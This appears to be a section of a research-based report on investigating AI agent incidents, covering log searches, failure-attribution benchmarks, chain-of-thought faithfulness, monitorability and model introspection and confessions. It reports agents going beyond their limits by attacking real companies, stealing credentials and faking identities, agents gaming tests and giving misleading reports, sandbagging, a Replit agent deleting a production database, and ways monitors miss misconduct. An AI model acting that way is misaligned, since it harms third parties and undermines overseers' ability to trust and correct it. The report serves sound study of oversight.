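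In Anthropic's most damaging incident, even the transcripts did not contain a clear rule, because the prompts had not said which systems were in scope. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises like ExploitGym, but with fictional targets. The fictional company in one test had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. The attack was unauthorised because the real company had never agreed to it, but a test transcript does not record that nobody sought the company's agreement.

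An intrusion may look like normal activity in the victim's log. Claude got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and a login with a guessed password can produce the same success entry as an employee's login. Nearby entries, such as dozens of failed attempts just before the login, might help investigators tell the two apart.

As in the Hugging Face case, investigators can understand some actions only by combining several organisations' logs. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware, so this installation was nothing unusual. The transcript showed why the package existed and what Claude did with the credentials it stole from the scanner.

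### Too many logs to read

Nobody at the accountancy firm read the file server's log, although it contained the answer. Large developers have the same problem, but with more logs than people could read.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to begin its search on July 23, 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. It had used AI agents to save time, but the search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic came across this set in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident in it, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January. Under a 30-day retention limit, these transcripts would have been deleted months earlier.

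The July count missed the fourth incident because the search did not include the relevant transcripts, so reading the others more carefully would not have helped. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from its training environments and from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial filter for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed these. The search found the four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

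Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before the larger search, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the impression that the search uncovered them. The incidents therefore served as a test of the search. The search found all four, which is reassuring, but four cases are very few. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, if its chances on each were independent. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like, which presumably made them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

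When a model reviews the logs, the agent's own statements in them can also mislead it. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's reasoning after a run for sabotage and recklessness. They would have missed the PyPI incident, because Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was taking place. The two-stage search did flag that incident, but it could still have missed similar cases.

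The Next Web doubts that many other developers could run a search this large. A company may therefore have no known incidents because it has done little to look for them.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Once investigators have the right transcript, they still have to find the mistake in it. Researchers call this task failure attribution. They have studied it mainly in multi-agent systems, where several agents with different roles pass work to one another.

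*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark Who&When. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems attempting questions that require web research, files and calculation. Of these failures, 126 come from systems that an algorithm assembled, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, which people designed by hand, and some of those logs run to 130 steps.

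The task is to name the decisive error in a failed run. A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, the same steps before it and suitably adjusted steps after it. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the answer. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the failures. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them and reached agreement.

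Who&When scores methods on step accuracy, the share of failures for which a method picks the exact step, and agent accuracy, the share for which it picks the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because an agent may act many times in one run and a method can name the right agent but the wrong step.

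In 2025, the best accuracy in identifying which agent caused a failure was 53.5%, achieved by giving GPT-4o the whole log at once. The best accuracy in identifying the step where the mistake happened was 14.2%, achieved by showing GPT-4o the log one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake it reported. On the longest logs, accuracy in identifying the step fell to nearly zero.

Methods improved considerably in 2026. Most of the new ones are designed to distinguish where an error begins from where it merely shows. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly reports that Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents, but another agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reaches the final answer. BLADE checks how each agent used the information it received. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses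 a model to draw a graph of which steps relied on which earlier ones, then traces suspected errors through it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called EMFA, which also looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress.

The other two methods compare the failed run with successful ones. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, which learns what normal runs look like and passes only the most unusual fifth of the steps, along with their neighbours, to a model for judgement. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on a model's internal activations as it processes the log.

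| Method | Source | Agent accuracy, all runs | Step accuracy, all runs | Step accuracy, Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 baselines | Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% | 8.8% |
| ReCast | Jin and colleagues | Not reported | 41.6% | 33.3% |
| EMFA | Liao and colleagues | 69.0% | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| BLADE | Guo and colleagues | 64.1% | 46.7% | 31.0% |
| DuoTrace | Zhang and colleagues | 72.3% | 50.0% | 31.0% |
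| DeFA | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% | Not reported |

The comparison with the 2025 figures is approximate. The overall figures for EMFA and BLADE weight the two groups by number of runs, while the 2025 figures weight them equally and include trials in which the model had the correct answer to the question. Better models account for part of the improvement. Deng and colleagues ran one of the 2025 methods, a binary search through the log, on the newer model GLM-5.2. It reached 31.5% step accuracy, compared with 52.7% for DeFA on the same model.

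Even the best of these methods picks the wrong step almost half the time, and on the longer Magentic-One logs, none picks the right step more than one time in three. Real incidents can be longer still. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An investigator could reasonably use such a method to decide where to start reading, but not to settle who was at fault.

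Scores are much higher on a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failures that its designers created by inserting an error into a run. Deng and colleagues report 80.3% step accuracy on a sample of 300, and Jin and colleagues report 91.4% on a larger set. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the inserted errors leave telltale signs in parts of the benchmark. In two of its agent systems, which supply more than half of the text runs, a simple word-based classifier found 95% to 100% of the errors while reading each step in isolation. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

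Models that Xu and Gao trained on that system's labels scored almost perfectly, but their scores dropped by 31 to 99 percentage points when the runs included plausible reasoning after the error. ReCast also trained on runs from Who&When Pro, so it may have learned similar shortcuts, though Xu and Gao did not test ReCast. The lower scores on Who&When, whose failures arose naturally, probably better indicate how well these methods would work in an investigation.

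The benchmark is still an imperfect guide, because it assumes that the cause is a step in the transcript. In the accountancy case, the agent's broad permissions, the model's training and the link between the folders all contributed, and none of them is a step. The transcript also showed the task as completed, so a method that looks for the cause of a failed task might find nothing to explain.

A more basic problem is that the Who&When labels are untested. Experts judged which correction would have saved each run, but did not rerun it to check. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that occurs alongside it. Their example is a set of safety tests in which attackers try to make agents act unsafely. Responses from online services carried the malicious content in 84.9% of the 9,199 runs where the attack worked, but also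 in 84.6% of the labelled test scenarios, so the high share does not show that such responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the data were compatible with no difference between service responses and local files. Before anyone claims a cause, Pakhomov and Nijkamp would require an experiment that restores the run at an intermediate point, changes only the suspected cause in what the agent sees, and lets the agent continue.

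## The model's reasoning as recorded at the time

The chain of thought in a transcript resembles a cockpit voice recording. Pilots talk in order to fly the aircraft, not to inform the investigators who later listen. A witness statement comes afterwards, from someone who knows how things turned out. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025) treats the chain of thought similarly, as a scratchpad that helps a model plan and remember.

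Unlike a cockpit tape, the scratchpad also helps produce the action. Each word the model writes depends on the words before it, so a change in the reasoning can change what the agent does. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Lanham and colleagues tested this on Claude models in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short and inserting mistakes. The final answer depended on the text much more for some tasks than for others.

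A more serious difference is that a cockpit microphone picks up alarms and engine noise whether or not the crew mention them, while a chain of thought contains only what the model writes. It can leave out a cause or give a wrong one. An agent may also write with a reader in mind. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had reason to do so, because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts.

Researchers can sometimes check the text against the model's internal activations, but for now investigators mostly have only the text. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no sign of such a check in METR's or OpenAI's report on the attack, and METR could not even query the research model that had carried out most of it. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long chains of thought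 and agents.

### Testing faithfulness with hints

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) traces the idea of faithfulness to Jacovi and Goldberg, who defined it in 2020 as how closely an explanation matches the model's true reasoning process. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers usually introduce a known influence on the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

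Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model now answers D, the hint presumably caused the change. The researcher then counts the new chain of thought as faithful if it gives the professor's opinion as a reason, and as unfaithful if it gives only other reasons. If the model answers anything other than D, the researcher excludes the run.

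Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young, they showed that features such as a suggested answer could change models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded using hints, the models used them more but mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

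Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The professor hint appeared in 5,976 runs (498 × 12). In 2,034 of them, about a third, the model switched to the professor's answer. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the reasoning as relying on the professor in 1,097 of these, so the faithfulness rate for this hint is 53.9%. Across the five hints that consist of added text, the models switched in 10,276 runs, and the judge classified 7,161 of these (69.7%) as faithful.

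The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. One model's rate is therefore a poor guide to another's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found, probably because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, or the model had changed.

The result depends heavily on the choice of judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 runs in two other ways. A search for telltale phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three models to judge the runs without such phrases raised the rate to 82.6%.

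| Hint | Runs in which the model switched | Faithful, by phrases and panel | Faithful, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

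Most of the disagreement over the professor comes from 883 runs that the phrase search and panel accepted but Sonnet rejected. The reasoning in these runs typically mentioned the professor, but Sonnet did not judge the answer to depend on that. An investigator can see that an agent's reasoning mentions a company policy, but faces the same difficulty in establishing whether the policy influenced the agent's action.

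In Sonnet's assessment, the models more readily acknowledged using a stolen answer key than deferring to a professor or to their own past answer. This is mildly encouraging for misconduct investigations, but it also means that deference to a user or another agent may be among the harder causes to find in the recorded reasoning.

Young also compared the reasoning with the answer the user would see, using a rougher keyword count. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the answer about 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An investigator who has only the agent's messages to its user therefore misses much of what the reasoning would reveal.

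### What a missing mention means

A model that switches its answer without mentioning the hint may not have used the hint. METR ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If a test's hints pointed to the right answers, switches like these would look like unfaithful reasoning. Young reduces this problem by using hints that point to wrong answers and settings that make the model's answers nearly repeatable.

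Even when a hint did change the answer, the reasoning may be incomplete rather than false. A professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for D, find some and accept them. Those arguments would then be part of the real cause of the answer, and the text would omit only what prompted the search. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this in three small models. They took chains of thought that never mentioned the hint and replaced them with three dots. The answer sometimes changed, so in those cases it had depended on the text. A separate analysis showed that such chains could carry part of the hint's influence to the answer.

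Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* samples would mention the hint. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, that chance reached nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. They interpret the rise with more attempts as a sign that the chains of thought are incomplete. The models rarely mentioned hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, however many attempts they had.

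A model can be likely to mention a hint at least once in 16 attempts even if it rarely does so in any single attempt. If it mentions the hint one time in ten, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. An incident happens once and leaves a single chain of thought, so investigators need the rate per attempt.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

METR's 2025 study gives a reason to expect some causes of a model's behaviour to appear in its written reasoning. If a model can do something only by working through it in writing, some of that work has to appear in the text. METR tested this with maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, giving them a clue to each answer so that a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

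Some clues contained the answer itself, while others had to be decoded, such as an email with a brainteaser whose solution was four less than the answer. To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR asked each model to decode them without writing anything first. If the model answered correctly no more than 1% of the time, METR counted the clue as requiring a chain of thought.

In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model might have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. None of the models tested needed written reasoning to use the three simple kinds of clue that METR had copied from Anthropic's earlier tests. This largely explains why the earlier tests found so much unfaithful reasoning.

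METR used a looser standard of faithfulness than the usual one. In its toy example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then wonders what 16 plus 7 is. METR accepts this because the model writes out the steps, even though it invented the dream. When METR required models to mention the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. The result therefore supports trusting the chain of thought about what an agent worked out, but much less about where it got the idea.

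METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and guess whether the model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. Even with this accuracy, a flag alone would prove little, because misconduct is usually rare. If ten runs in 10,000 had used a clue, o3 would probably catch all ten and wrongly flag about 380 others.

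Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their use of clues. They often succeeded with easy clues but did not change the result for hard ones. They used only prompts, however, and METR notes that training might teach a model to hide its reasoning more effectively. The clues were also artificial, and METR had told the models to use them. METR expects simple behaviour, such as flattering a user or treating some job applicants less favourably, to leave little or no trace in the recorded reasoning.

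### Models that need to write less

METR's argument applies only to tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning, and newer models can do more without it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on how easily monitors can catch a misbehaving model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that help monitors do this are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

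Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had looked for the causes a month earlier in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They measured how well models perform without a chain of thought and how well they can control its contents. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training also performed better without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture also improved this performance. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text written by other models could each make models better at controlling their reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that monitoring models through their chain of thought will become harder as models become more intelligent.

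The outlook had seemed better in March 2026, when OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and became worse at it with more of this later training. The November study reports only that some later training can increase control, so it does not flatly contradict the March result. But it makes that result a weak basis for trusting a newer model.

Developers have known about the risk for some time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable reasoning a useful but fragile opportunity and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the paper. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by September 2026, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text.

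The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This training improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less readable. But a chain of thought can help predict an output without explaining it, because a well-argued excuse may also reveal what a model is about to do. An investigator would want hint tests on the retrained models before relying on their stated reasons.

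### Long runs

Long agent runs should give investigators more reasoning to read, because an agent that works for hours has plans to make and results to remember. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, and that monitors do better when they read the reasoning as well as the actions. The Hugging Face attack fits this pattern, since many of the agents wrote openly about the scorer and exceeding their task. OpenAI has said, in a passage Henry quotes, that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was not running the monitor at the time, so this is a prediction by an interested party, though the transcripts make it plausible.

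A long run also gives a motive many chances to appear in the recorded reasoning. If one motive shaped ten decisions and had a 30% chance of appearing at each, it would appear at least once about 97% of the time. But this assumes the chances are independent, and a model that had learned to leave a motive out would probably do so at every step.

But a long run also includes many small actions that need little thought. In the accountancy case, one of these was deleting a folder without first listing its contents. The agent wrote that the folder held superseded drafts, which is fair evidence that it believed it was removing drafts. It didn't mention the client's uploads, but that is much weaker evidence that it was unaware of their link to the folder. It may never have noticed the link, or it may have processed a sign of it without writing anything down.

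A plan in the recorded reasoning is stronger evidence than the absence of one. How much the absence counts depends on whether the agent could have done the same thing without writing a plan down. Investigators would need to test that on the exact model involved. They also need to test stated beliefs, such as Claude's repeated claim in one of Anthropic's incidents that it was in a simulation.

### Summaries written by another model

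Outsiders often cannot read the chain of thought, because developers of the leading closed models commonly show users a summary written by another model instead. The real cause can be left out either when the agent writes its reasoning or when the second model summarizes it. If the original reasoning mentioned the real cause in 70% of cases and the summary kept 90% of those mentions, a reader would find the cause in 63% of cases. A hint test on the summaries alone could not show which model had left it out.

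A July 2026 incident at AISI shows how confusing a summary can be. AISI had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and without the developers' usual misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

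Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that at one point the summary broke off, and the smaller model appeared to refuse to help with social engineering, breaking into accounts or getting round security, before the summary resumed. AISI took this as support for the view that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive.

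AISI's reading is reasonable, because the smaller model probably took something in the original text for a plan to deceive people. But the hacking challenge itself could also have led to talk of breaking into accounts, and a cautious summariser might have refused to summarise that. The refusal also doesn't show whether Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was real. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and its early analysis gave mixed results.

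The original reasoning at that point would be better evidence than the refusal. A reader who did not know that a second model had written the summary could also take the refusal to mean that Mythos 5 had objected to its own plan and then carried on. The objection came from the second model, which took no part in the attack.

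## The model's explanation when asked afterwards

In the accountancy case, how much the agent's admission of carelessness counts as evidence depends on what was in the model's context when the employee asked, eleven days later. The employee may have returned to the original session, pasted the transcript into a new one, or opened a new chat without the transcript.

### Three ways of asking

In the original session, the model has the instruction, its own command and the success code. It may also have its earlier reasoning, although some agent software drops this or summarises long sessions to save space. When it answers a later question, it can also draw on earlier activations, the internal numbers that it computes as it processes text and that determine its next word. These could in principle hold traces of why it chose a command, which a reader of the transcript would not have. But nothing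 in the session mentions the link to Uploads, so the agent could not have named it as a cause.

If an investigator pastes the transcript into a new session, or attaches a log file, and asks what went wrong, the model has little to go on besides the text. It reads about the agent's actions much as a person or a different model would, so a convincing explanation may show only that the model is good at interpreting transcripts. But if the investigator gives the same version of the model the same text in its original format, the model computes practically the same activations again, and the new session is as good as the original one.

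Without a transcript, the model has only the question and whatever it learned in training about its own habits. It can guess what a model like itself might have done, but it has no evidence of what happened in the incident.

Even a model's guesses about its own habits can be poor. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, compared what seven models said about taking shortcuts at work with what they did as coding agents. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 of its answers to workplace dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks. Across the seven models, stated willingness to take shortcuts was practically unrelated to actual cheating. The study covered only seven models, and the dilemmas differed from the coding tasks, but investigators should still give little weight to a model's assurance, in a fresh session, that it would never do such a thing.

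### Whether a model knows more than an observer

People also misreport the causes of their own behaviour. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, in which people were sure why they had chosen something, although the experimenters could show that the choice had other causes. The participants could not observe those causes, so a sincere answer could still be wrong.

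Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar error in a model. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the sum, another works out that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. An agent's account of a deletion could likewise fit every entry in the log and still be wrong about how the agent came to act.

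Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without observing their own behaviour. To test for privileged access in a model, researchers compare the model's self-report with the judgement of another model that has seen the same text.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applied this test to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Four models each wrote a sentence and judged their own temperature, and other models judged that temperature from the prompt and the sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the models were no more accurate about themselves than the other models were. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another review, takes this as a sign that apparent introspection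 may be general reasoning about how models behave.

Other tests favour the model's own account. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own workings did so better than other models trained to explain those same workings, even when the other models were more capable. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also found that a model explaining itself did better than an outside explainer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more useful for predicting what the original model would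 do next, even when the substitutes came from stronger models.

The advantage may come only from similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites an objection by Song and colleagues that models predict similar models better, and each model is most similar to itself. Lindsey accepts that models have some privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but doesn't think these results show that models examine their own processing. The results also show how well a model knows its behaviour across many questions, while an investigator needs the cause of one deletion. A small average advantage is weak evidence that any one answer is correct.

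### Planted thoughts

Lindsey's own experiments at Anthropic addressed the problem more directly by planting a known state inside a model and asking the model about it. To get a pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activations when the prompt asked about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

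When the thought was planted at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named it about 20% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted thought. At those rates, a "yes" is strong evidence that a thought was planted, but a "no" is very weak evidence that none was. If researchers plant a thought in half the trials, a "no" lowers the chance that one is present only from 50% to about 44%. When researchers didn't tell the model what to look for and just asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the planted word.

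Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to questioning an agent about an act. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When he added the activation pattern for "bread" before the forced reply, the model more often said it had meant the word. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect, so the model seems to have relied on its earlier activations to answer.

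This is the best evidence that questioning the model in the original session can reveal information the transcript does not contain. It also calls for caution, because the model accepted responsibility for a word it had not chosen and invented a reason for it. Ferrara (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that people can also fail to notice when someone has swapped the outcome of their choice.

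Follow-up studies differ on how widespread the ability is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found it in open-weight models and traced it to a circuit in which some features detect a disturbance and suppress others that produce a "no" by default. Training models to refuse requests seems to hold the ability back, perhaps because it teaches them to deny having thoughts. When the researchers disabled the refusal mechanism in Google's Gemma 3 27B, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. A model's denial may therefore reflect how its developer trained it to talk about itself.

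*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. Gemma named the planted concept about a third of the time and gave false alarms in 0.3% of 972 trials.

Ferrara got a much worse result from eight open-weight models. He altered part of a model's computation while it worked on an ordinary benchmark question, then asked the model whether anything had changed, either immediately or after it had finished the task. Given one altered and one unaltered run, the models' reports would have picked out the altered one 50.07% of the time, no better than guessing. A simple classifier that read the activations detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, so the information was there. Ferrara's largest model had 15 billion parameters, compared with Gemma's 27 billion, so size may explain part of the difference. He leaves the question open for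 larger models.

Even when a model correctly answers "yes" to having an injected thought, it may not be detecting the injection itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported injected thoughts in these trials too, even though they had been instructed to distinguish the two cases. They apparently detected that something was odd but not where it came from. This is discouraging for an investigator who suspects prompt injection and needs to establish whether the push came from a document or from the model itself.

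### Training models to admit misconduct

A model's account might omit actions that the model could have described. Ozer and Nti gave coding agents 20 small tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass all five. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or made its program satisfy the faulty one. Two Claude models never cheated and reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 runs. The other five models cheated in 467 runs.

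| Model | Runs with cheating | Reasoning recognised the conflict | Report explained it clearly | Recognised it, but the report was silent or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 120 | 0 | 98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 91 | 19 | 32 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 82 | 30 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 78 | 23 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 70 | 0 |

In their reasoning, the agents recognised the conflict in 97% of these runs, but they explained it clearly in only 30% of their reports. Many of the other reports were literally true. An agent that wrote "all tests pass" was right, but it left out how it had made them pass. The exact counts deserve some caution because two AI judges, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the reports, though both had to agree. Nobody had accused these agents of anything, and a direct question might have prompted them to disclose more. Evidence alone may not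 be enough to get an accurate report. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found that among agents that acted first and asked permission later, supplying the true log reduced false reports only from 80% to 71%.

Developers have therefore tried to train models to admit misbehaviour. In OpenAI's "confessions" work of December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. They rewarded honesty in the confession separately from performance on the task, so an admission need not reduce the model's reward for the answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the confessions seldom missed misbehaviour. But an investigator also needs to know how often models confess to things they did not do, since a model that confessed to everything would never miss any misbehaviour.

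Another group trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and found that the models also became more willing to admit hidden objectives. *Split Personality Training* keeps the honest personality in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off during the model's normal work, so the training doesn't change how the model behaves there. But an investigator would have to remember that the model giving the explanation, with the adapter on, is slightly different from the one that acted.

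In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a similar add-on to make models describe habits learned in training. They implanted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained a single adapter to make each model report its own. They then tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An AI investigator using the adapter, with ten guesses per model, identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

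The adapter was weaker on underlying causes. One test model had learned to exploit dozens of biases in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Its answers disclosed 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter, compared with 2 without it. They never disclosed the aim behind all of these behaviours, which was to get high scores.

False admissions were also common. Two models had learned to sandbag (underperform on purpose). With the adapter attached, 33% of their answers claimed some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from models that did not sandbag. If an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model sandbags, one such admission should raise that only to about 19%.

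Accuracy also depends on the base model. When Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3 models of different sizes, the smallest model described its implanted behaviour correctly 37.7% of the time and the largest 77.3%. However, they did most of their work on Llama 3.3 70B, and Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that Llama's introspection is unreliable. The rates for Llama may therefore not hold for other models.

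The wording of the question can supply the content of a false confession. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested 14 models with planted quirks and found that confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the question. A control model with no planted quirk also gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession about maximising engagement and data, and its details came largely from the question. If an employee asks "Why did you ignore the rules and delete the client's files?", the model may likewise confess to ignoring the rules because the question says it did.

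Lie detectors can't yet reliably tell true accounts from false ones. Cooney and colleagues, at AISI, trained 13 models to hide a behaviour and deny it. They scored detectors by averaging the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing would score 50%. Two earlier detectors that used the models' internal activations or word probabilities scored 52% and 50%, and a new one scored 65%. A model that read the chain of thought scored 82%, partly because the researchers had selected test models whose reasoning revealed what they believed. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs.

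### Confessions after real deletions

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to software investor Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying it "panicked", ran commands without permission and "destroyed all production data". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database. It said a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

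The confession therefore overstated the damage and could have led Lemkin to give up on data he could recover. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up the claim or not known about the recovery options, but he could not tell which from its apologies. He could easily test the claim about the rollback, but he could not confirm from any log that the agent had panicked. People often say they panicked after making a mistake, and a model that learned to explain itself from human writing might give the same explanation regardless of what had happened inside it.

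Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions out of 100. The agent had little evidence about his losses on which to base a rating, and it was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

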